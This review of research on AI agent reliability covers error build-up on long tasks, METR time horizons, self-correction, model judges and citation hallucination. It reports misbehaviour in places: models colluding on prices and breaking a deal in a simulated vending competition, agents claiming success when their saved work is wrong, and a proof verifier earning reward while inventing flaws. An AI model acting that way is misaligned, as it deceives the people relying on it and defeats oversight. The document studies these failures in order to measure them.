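*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten models with downloadable weights on a more realistic set of 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks were grouped by how long a person would need, from under five minutes ("short") to over two hours ("very long"). With a standard agent setup, the average success rate fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones and 51% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52% on very long ones.

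Khanal and colleagues argue that this decline is faster than independent errors would produce, because an agent that makes a mistake tends to persist in it. They treat a long task as four short ones in a row. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the prediction for long ones is 0.758⁴, or 33%, and its actual score was only 22%. But the same calculation gives a different picture for most of the other models:

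| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 43% | 44% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 31% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 30% | 63% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 0.4% | 2% |

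Eight of the ten did better than predicted, some only slightly. Results on medium tasks fit the argument better, since six models fell below the prediction for two short tasks in a row.

Differences between tasks can explain why success often falls more slowly than the formula predicts. If a model always solves one kind of task and never solves another, and short tasks are split evenly between the two, it succeeds on 50% of them. The formula then predicts about 6% success on tasks four times as long, but the model will still solve half of those if they are split the same way.

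The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to the number of steps a model needs. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks taking a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. With partial credit, average scores in software engineering fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while those in document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

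As further evidence of persistent errors, Khanal and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing any part of the task in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. That could equally mean that long tasks are harder to begin, so their study only weakly supports the claim that errors cluster. The altered histories of Sinha and colleagues remain the better evidence. The rate of decline also depends on the task. In Mittal's tasks each step depends on the one before, whereas an agent that edits code can run the tests, see a failure and correct it.

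In a second setup, agents could save notes that the software added to the prompt at every turn. On long and very long tasks, the notes made little difference to four models and lowered the partial-credit scores of the other six, with Kimi K2.5 falling from 0.85 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the steps and context that the notes used up. Their software capped the input for each run at 120,000 tokens, so the notes might have worked better with a higher cap.

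### What incoherence looks like

Agents repeat actions that have already failed, forget what they have done, or act on mistaken beliefs about their progress. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimate that earlier mistakes appeared to lead to later ones in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks simulated in text).

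In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. In an ALFWorld run, the agent repeatedly left out of its notes which objects it had visited and what it had done at each. Other agents misjudged their progress, or noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause, which made their next plan flawed. Sinha and colleagues warn that judging individual steps in such records is subjective, so the percentages are rough.

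Khanal and colleagues tried to detect breakdowns automatically. They call a run a "meltdown" when the entropy of its last five tool calls, a measure of how mixed they are, rises above 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools. DeepSeek V3 did so in 19% of very long runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while no other model exceeded 4%. Khanal and colleagues think the stronger models melt down more because they attempt more ambitious strategies. However, the measure misses the simplest loops, because five calls to the same tool have an entropy of zero. It can also flag an agent that has good reason to switch between tools.

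Vending-Bench, a benchmark by Andon Labs, tests coherence over a much longer period. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and pays daily fees. Each run takes many millions of tokens. The score is the average over five runs, which reduces the effect of a single lucky run.

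Futurism describes a trial in a newspaper's offices in which one AI agent ran a real kiosk and another acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and lost its money. The purchases suggest that the agents had lost sight of making a profit, but they could also have remembered the goal and judged badly.

In the simulation, newer models stay in business. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on Vending-Bench 2 in early 2026. Andon Labs later had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models also coordinated prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it.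 This may have been strategy rather than forgetfulness, so a broken commitment is not necessarily a sign of incoherence. Each model's balance also depended on its rivals' decisions, so these figures are not comparable with scores from solo runs.

### How long a task can models complete?

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR developed. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has an AI agent attempt it several times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It is measured in human time, while horizon length in the experiments above is a number of steps.

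| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The GPT-5 figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the two Opus figures from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos Preview figure from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, came out on 20 November 2026. The GPT-6 Astra figure is second-hand, from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information and adds that the horizon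 now doubles about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because long tasks are scarce and hard to time. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

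Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily after that. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Progress on paid work has also been fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

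### Why failures persist as tasks get longer

A model with a 50% horizon of one working week should fail about half of all week-long tasks, and would be more dependable only on much shorter ones. As an illustration, if errors came at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Halving the error rate would double all three horizons, but the model would still fail half the tasks at its new 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks.

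The average also combines very different success rates on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Retrying would not help with the tasks it always fails.

METR stresses that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works, and that agents usually finish much faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. So a week-long horizon also does not mean that an agent can stay coherent for a week. A model can gain a longer horizon by writing a whole program in one go, even if it would still lose track over thousands of small steps.

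Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. The November update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

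Company data suggest the same. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success with records of how AI performs on work inside OpenAI and Google. The horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam used horizons extrapolated from other benchmark scores, not METR's measurements, so the extrapolation may explain part of the gap.

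## Can a model, or a second model, reliably check the work?

Models can sometimes check work reliably. A model that only rereads its own answer can make a right answer wrong as well as fix a wrong one, and several models that agree may all have made the same mistake. Models trained to grade work do much better, though some have approved a false proof.

### Reviewing an answer without new information

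In the simplest check, a model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and then answers again with the review in its context. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside help, such as a search result, a program's output or a hint that the first answer was wrong.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models of that time could check their own work. On 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. It rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. Some earlier studies had reported gains that depended on using an answer key in this way. This prevents the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, but someone who already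 has the answers doesn't need the model to find them.

Another reported gain from self-correction, in a writing task with set constraints, came from a review prompt that explained the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### How newer models do

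In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 models with downloadable weights, including several reasoning models. Self-correction lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no questions about a passage, but for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Prompts and token limits varied between models, so these counts are only a rough guide.

Whether a review helps depends on three numbers. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

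change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 first got 79.5% of the GSM8K problems right. Its review repaired 48.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 4.2% of the right ones:

0.205 × 0.481 − 0.795 × 0.042 = +0.065

Accuracy therefore rose by 6.5 percentage points. A model that started at 95% and corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates would lose 1.6 points, because it has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. So a review helps a strong model only if it almost never changes a right answer.

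The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five versions on 11 models, using the yes/no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, while pressing the model to change its answer introduced more errors than it corrected.

Self-correction works better when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models Boolean satisfiability problems, in which the model has to find values that make a logical formula true. Finding the values can be hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula. When the models reviewed their own answers, they removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from 97% to 100%. Answers to expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam can't be checked so easily. On those, Gemini 2.5 Pro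 corrected wrong answers to 10.6% of the questions but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 9.3%, a net gain too small to be statistically significant.

Reasoning models may also gain less because they already recheck their work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that they had little or no "blind spot" for errors in their own output, while direct-answering models often had a large one. Adding the word "Wait" to DeepSeek-V3's output raised its accuracy from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports only marginal gains from adding review steps to DeepSeek-V3, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on how the review is triggered.

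### Correction with outside feedback

Feedback from outside a model can provide information that the model's own review lacks. In *Beyond Introspection*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to accept GPT-4's answers or send them back for another attempt. Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 scored 86.1% without review, 83.4% when it reviewed its own answers and 87.9% when the small model reviewed them.

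The small model had learned from labelled right and wrong answers to similar questions, which gave it information GPT-4 lacked when criticizing its own answers. But the gain was small, and questions in two of the four sets had only two options, so rejecting one effectively selected the other.

Running code also provides outside feedback, and revision failed without it in a test described in the section on code execution and proof checkers. Lu and colleagues corrected DeepSeek-R1's traces and found that even feedback the model accepts may not repair the final answer.

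### Prompt-only protocols

A prompt-only protocol uses written instructions, with no separate software to enforce them, to make a model verify its claims, label its uncertainty or stop when it lacks information. The "Wait" result shows that a few words can trigger checking that a model is already able to do. However, a model can write "verified" or "confidence: 0.9" without having checked the claim. A confidence label of 0.9 is useful only if about 90% of the claims with that label are right.

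Zou (2025), in *Box Maze*, makes much larger claims for this approach. The proposed system has a "memory loop" that timestamps each step, a "logic loop" that looks for contradictions, and a "heart anchor" that stops the model when its rules conflict. Zou had DeepSeek-V3, Doubao and Qwen act out this system, rather than building it, in about 50 scenarios, many of which put the model under emotional pressure. In some, the user's survival supposedly depended on the model admitting to a conversation that had never happened. Zou reports that the protocol reduced failures from 40% to below 1%.

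That comparison used only 20 scenarios, so a single failure would have meant a 5% failure rate. Even if there were no failures, the true rate could be as high as 14%, since a model that fails 14% of the time would still pass all 20 scenarios about once in 20 tries. Zou also removed each of the three parts in turn and reports failure rates of 45%, 28% and 35%. These cannot be shares of the ten scenarios that Zou says each test used, because any share of ten would be a multiple of 10%.

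The scoring favoured the protocol too. In one test, a user liked apples yesterday, hates them today and claims never to lie. The ordinary model sensibly replied that tastes can change, but Zou classed this as a failure to address the contradiction. The model following the protocol declared a "system deadlock" and passed. In another test, the protocol failed to stop a request that escalated over several rounds, which Zou interpreted as confirming the limits of the design's first phase.

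A fair test would need a control prompt of the same length that asks the model to be careful but leaves out the three loops. Without it, we couldn't tell whether any long warning might work just as well. People who had not seen the protocol would write the test tasks, which would be kept out of its development. They would include ordinary questions, because a model that always stops would pass every pressure test. Graders would not know which prompt had produced each response, so someone would have to remove labels such as "boundary trigger". The test would also have to be much larger, because even with no failures, it takes about 300 scenarios to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

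### Voting and debate

Answer sampling, also called self-consistency, runs a model on a question several times with some randomness and returns the most common final answer. In a debate, several copies of a model answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

Huang and colleagues compared the two on all 1,319 GSM8K problems, using GPT-3.5. A single response was right 76.7% of the time.

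| Responses per question | Voting | Debate among three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Voting and debate both beat a single response, but voting did better than debate with the same number of responses, and a second round of debate did not help. This may be because a persuasive mistake can spread between debaters but not between separate samples. This is one experiment on a 2023 model, so it does not show how well current models debate.

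Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will usually win. But if the same wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, taking more samples makes that wrong answer more likely to win. Voting on whole answers also requires answers that software can match, such as numbers. It works less well for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may look nothing alike. A later section covers voting on single steps.

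### Three judges with the same false premise

A model judge receives the question and the answer, sometimes with a source or marking scheme, and returns a score or verdict. Developers often use several judges and release an answer only if they all approve it. This helps less if the judges make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each of three judges approves 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve a wrong answer is

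0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of the wrong answers rest on a false premise that all three judges accept. They might all have learned the same wrong title for an internet standard, like the one DeepSeek-R1 gave for RFC 3866. All three approve these answers. On the other 95%, their errors are independent, and each judge approves about 5.3%, so each still approves 10% of wrong answers overall. The chance that all three approve a wrong answer is now

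0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

or 50 in 1,000.

| Judges who must all approve | Wrong answers released per 1,000, independent errors | Wrong answers released per 1,000, shared false premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 |

Testing the judges one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each has the same error rate in both cases. Adding more judges that accept the premise doesn't help either, so someone has to look up the title.

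### Models trained to grade proofs

Competition mathematics provides the best evidence that models can learn to check their own work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws. They set out to train this tendency away.

First, mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and a verifier model learned to predict these scores. But the verifier could earn full reward for the right score while inventing the flaws it reported. The researchers therefore trained another model, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the reported flaws were real, and made its verdict part of the verifier's reward. Finally, they trained the proof-writing model to grade each of its own proofs:

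reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A model that writes a worthless proof scores 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails, and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians confirmed that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. The model had no outside feedback while it worked, but unlike the models Huang and colleagues tested, it had learned from expert grades how to check proofs.

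Model judges can still grade advanced proofs too generously. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that averaging model-assigned grades gave DeepSeekMath-V2 a score of 73.8 on one set of these proofs, 11.9 points above the human rating. A different scoring rule reduced the gap to 4.2 points.

A later system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra officially entered the 2026 IMO. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold, without a proof checker or other tools (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*). It searched for proofs much as DeepSeekMath-V2 had, but with three versions of the model. Two of these, one trained further on examples and the other by reinforcement learning, also judged the proofs. Each judged a proof eight times, and the system accepted the proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks.

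Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule and several alternatives on 300 proofs:

| Judges | Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Example-trained version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
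| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The two trained versions caught many of each other's mistakes. Together they rejected most correct proofs, but this did less harm than it might seem, because a rejected proof could still be revised or become the final submission. Accepting a wrong proof, however, would have ended the search for a better one.

Two wrong proofs received full marks in all 24 judgments. One had a minor gap, but a counterexample refuted the other. Adding the general model as a third judge caught neither and removed two correct proofs.

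A similar problem appeared in the competition. The system's judges estimated its total at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave it. After the competition, a separate jury of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made about the same estimate. Both groups gave too much credit for the same two problems, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a "shared blind spot". Using models from different companies did not remove this blind spot. The jury also decided which of the 300 proofs counted as correct, so any mistakes it shared with the system's judges would not appear in the table.

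Awarding partial credit is harder still. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs worth 0 to 7 points. They measured agreement between graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. Two human experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time and scored 0.76 for agreement with each other. None of the 20 models tested reached that score when compared with the experts.

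### Finding errors in agents' work

An agent may report success when its work is wrong. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent replies that it has updated a spending report. The saved report puts the user's Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved adds up to $1,832.48. A judge that sees only the reply cannot find this error.

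A judge called Sauron searches both the saved files and the log of the agent's actions. A separate step compares each finding with its source, and Sauron accepts a verdict only if findings that pass this check support it. Its developers tested it on 2,586 requirements from 100 personal assistant tasks, which people had already marked as met or unmet. Sauron scored 0.96 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures a judge finds with the share of its reported failures that are real. A judge that saw only the agent's reply scored no higher than 0.70 with any of eight models.

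In another test, Sauron detected 97% of planted failures and raised false alarms on 2% of clean runs. Two competing judges did worse than Sauron even with the full log, so access to the evidence was not enough. However, the judge in these tests had a list of specific requirements to check, which is easier than finding an unknown error in a long run.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this harder task. It contains logs of 148 agent runs in which people marked 841 errors by type and location. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored only 11% for getting both right.

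Results since then have been mixed. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a judge using the much older GPT-4o came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of 143 TRAIL runs and never found the exact step. Sauron was better at identifying an error's type, its location, and the two together than TRAIL's original judge and Gandalf, Sauron's closest competitor on the assistant tasks. The scores for location and for the two together are the share of marked errors that a judge finds, so false alarms do not lower them.

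Finding the error that caused a run to fail also remains difficult. On a different set of agent tasks, the best method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) identified the step that caused the failure 34% of the time on average, ahead of leading models given only a direct prompt. On software tasks averaging about 120 steps, it succeeded 24% of the time. A developer who used it to choose where to restart a failed run would usually pick the wrong step.

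## Does access to sources stop a model from inventing facts?

Access to sources reduces invented facts, often by a lot, but does not stop them. Models that can search the web seldom cite works that do not exist, but they still often cite a real work for a claim it does not support. Automatic checkers can find many of these errors, but when errors are rare, most of the claims they flag are correct.

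### How retrieval works

Three judges that have learned the same wrong title for an internet standard cannot correct one another, but looking up the document would settle the matter. Retrieval automates the lookup. Software searches for relevant text and adds it to the model's context before the model answers, a method that researchers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Errors can enter at every stage:

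| Stage | What happens | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model turns the question into search terms | The terms contain a false premise, such as the wrong title |
| Search | A search engine or database returns a ranked list | The right document is missing or far down the list |
| Selection | Software or the model picks pages and passages | It picks an outdated version or skips the passage that matters |
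| Insertion | Software adds the passages to the context | It adds only a snippet, or cuts the text off too early |
| Answer | The model writes an answer with citations | The model adds details that the passages lack, or cites the wrong source |

If something goes wrong before the model writes its answer, the right evidence may never reach it, and it may summarise its sources accurately but still give a wrong answer. A better search engine can help with that, but not when the model has the right evidence and departs from it.

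### How much search helps

Search is close to a complete solution for short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. An estimated 3% of the test's questions are faulty, so there is little room for improvement. From memory alone, o3 scored 49%.

Search also helps with longer answers. On FActScore, which checks the individual claims in a long answer, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 3.7% to 37.7% for seven models without browsing. With browsing, the rates for five of those models were between 1.0% and 5.7%. OpenAI also estimated that 4.5% of claims from GPT-5 with reasoning were incorrect in real ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, compared with 12.7% for o3.

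Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult even when models can search. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assault. The night before the crime, he said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the model has to decide whether a witness may testify to that remark. Another model then asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three rounds.

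The instructions require citations for factual claims. A model judge looks up the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. For programming, the judge looks for packages, imports and functions that do not exist, and counts the whole answer as hallucinated if it finds even one.

| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
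|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by less than a third. But the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude in programming, perhaps by chance. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did in law, where its rate was 46.4% with neither.

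These rates are far higher than OpenAI's, partly because HalluHard's questions call for obscure details. OpenAI also counted only incorrect claims, whereas HalluHard counts true claims too if the cited source does not support them. The models date from late 2025, and more capable models in the same family generally hallucinated less, so the newest ones may do better.

Models hallucinated more in later rounds on questions that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later, which Fan and colleagues attribute to self-conditioning. On programming questions, the hallucination rate fell from round to round as the follow-ups narrowed to a single function or bug, so changes in the questions may explain part of the rise on the citation questions.

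Outside knowledge also helps less than one might expect when a model lacks a fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues used two models to retest 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. Confabulations, the errors that no rewording of the question corrected, were the hardest to fix, even with outside knowledge. Models may also fail to recognise when they need help. In a separate test of 350 short questions by Fan and colleagues, models tended to decline questions about artworks and papers that did not exist, but to guess about real, obscure ones.

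### Three ways a citation can fail

A citation may refer to a work that does not exist, or to a real work that does not support the claim. A source may also support the claim but be wrong.

In one of HalluHard's examples, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA was designed to have questions whose answers do not change over time. The paper exists and the citation details were correct, so checking only those would not have revealed the error.

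For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how many claims had a wrong reference and how many lacked support. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. Subtracting the share with a wrong reference from the overall hallucination rate therefore gives the share with a correct reference that does not support the claim:

| Share of claims | Wrong or nonexistent reference | Correct reference, no support | Correct reference and support |
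|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both models. But it hardly changed the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a real source that did not support them. Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude, which cited encyclopedias more often. This probably explains some of the difference between them.

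HalluHard does not measure how often models accurately cite sources that are themselves wrong, because it passes any claim that a real source supports. Many published papers, for example, contain invented references of the kind Yin counted. A model that copies one of these references reproduces its source accurately but cites a work that does not exist.

### Checking claims one at a time

To find unsupported claims, a checker splits an answer into statements that can be true or false on their own, searches for evidence on each one, and labels the statement based on that evidence. The sentence about SimpleQA contains at least three such claims: that the questions are challenging, that they cover diverse topics, and that they include time-sensitive knowledge, which is the only one of the three that is wrong.

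Yu and colleagues label claims as supported, unsupported or unknown. "Unknown" means that the available evidence cannot settle the claim, and they stress that this is not a favourable verdict. The same claim, such as the invented population of Freedonia, can be unsupported if the task requires a particular document but only unknown if any source will do.

HalluHard's judge searches up to five times for each claim. It typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF per search, and keeps roughly 1,500 words of the most relevant text. An older checker, SAFE, reads only search-engine snippets, so it can miss support deeper in a document.

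To test HalluHard's judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases. The judge agreed with their consensus in 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The judge also agreed with them on whether the reference itself was correct in 97.0% of cases.

Agreement alone does not show which way a checker errs. That takes two other measures:

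precision = unsupported claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged

recall = unsupported claims flagged ÷ all unsupported claims

A checker that misjudges 120 of 1,000 claims has 88% agreement. If 300 of those claims are unsupported, the true hallucination rate is 30%. If all 120 errors are false alarms, the checker flags 420 claims, giving a measured rate of 42%, with 71% precision and 100% recall. If all 120 are misses, it flags 180, giving a measured rate of 18%, with 100% precision and 60% recall. HalluHard's rates are therefore best read as approximate.

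The judge also extracts only claims that come with a reference, so it misses uncited ones, including unproved steps that a model presents as standard results.

### When invented citations are rare

Checking whether a reference is genuine is hard to do at scale, though it should be easier than checking whether it supports a claim. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on 2,526 bibliography entries in *HALLMARK*. The 1,036 valid entries come mostly from major machine learning conferences. The rest have errors of 14 types, such as an invented DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a real paper with the wrong authors. The researchers made most of the faulty entries by altering real ones.

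Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory, flagged 91.6% of the hallucinated entries and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the valid ones. More than half of the entries in the main test set are hallucinated, so about 87% of Sonnet's flags were correct.

Precision depends heavily on b, the share of citations that are hallucinated:

precision = b × recall ÷ (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger consider 2% realistic for a conference. Of 1,000 citations, 20 would then be hallucinated and 980 valid. Sonnet would correctly flag 20 × 0.916, or about 18, and wrongly flag 980 × 0.161, or about 158. Only about 10% of its flags would be right, although its recall and false positive rate have not changed. The same calculation for other checkers gives:

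| Checker | Hallucinated entries found (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| Rule-based program, then Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

If a checker finds 90% of the hallucinated entries, it can wrongly flag at most about 1.8% of the valid ones before more than half of its flags are wrong.

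Access to sources did not solve this problem. With database lookups, GPT-5.1 found more hallucinated entries but also raised more false alarms. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no record of it, although none of the databases is complete. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend flagging an entry only if several databases lack it or its details contradict a record, and sending the other doubtful cases to a person.

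The best system in the table starts with a rule-based program and passes only the uncertain entries to Sonnet. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its result as an upper limit. Even at that limit, about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

Invented citations may also be much rarer than 2%. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection software, examined the 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS 2025 conference and found fabricated citations in 53. A later study classified 100 of these citations. If those 100 were the only ones and each paper had 50 references, about 0.04% of the references would be fabricated. At that rate, the best system would raise about 90 false alarms for every fabricated citation it found. The true rate could be higher, because GPTZero may have missed some.

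The false positive rates also vary. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% on a separate set with papers from 2024 and 2025, many too recent to be in its training data. Opus 4.7's rate on the main test was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. For some models, rewording the prompt changed the rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

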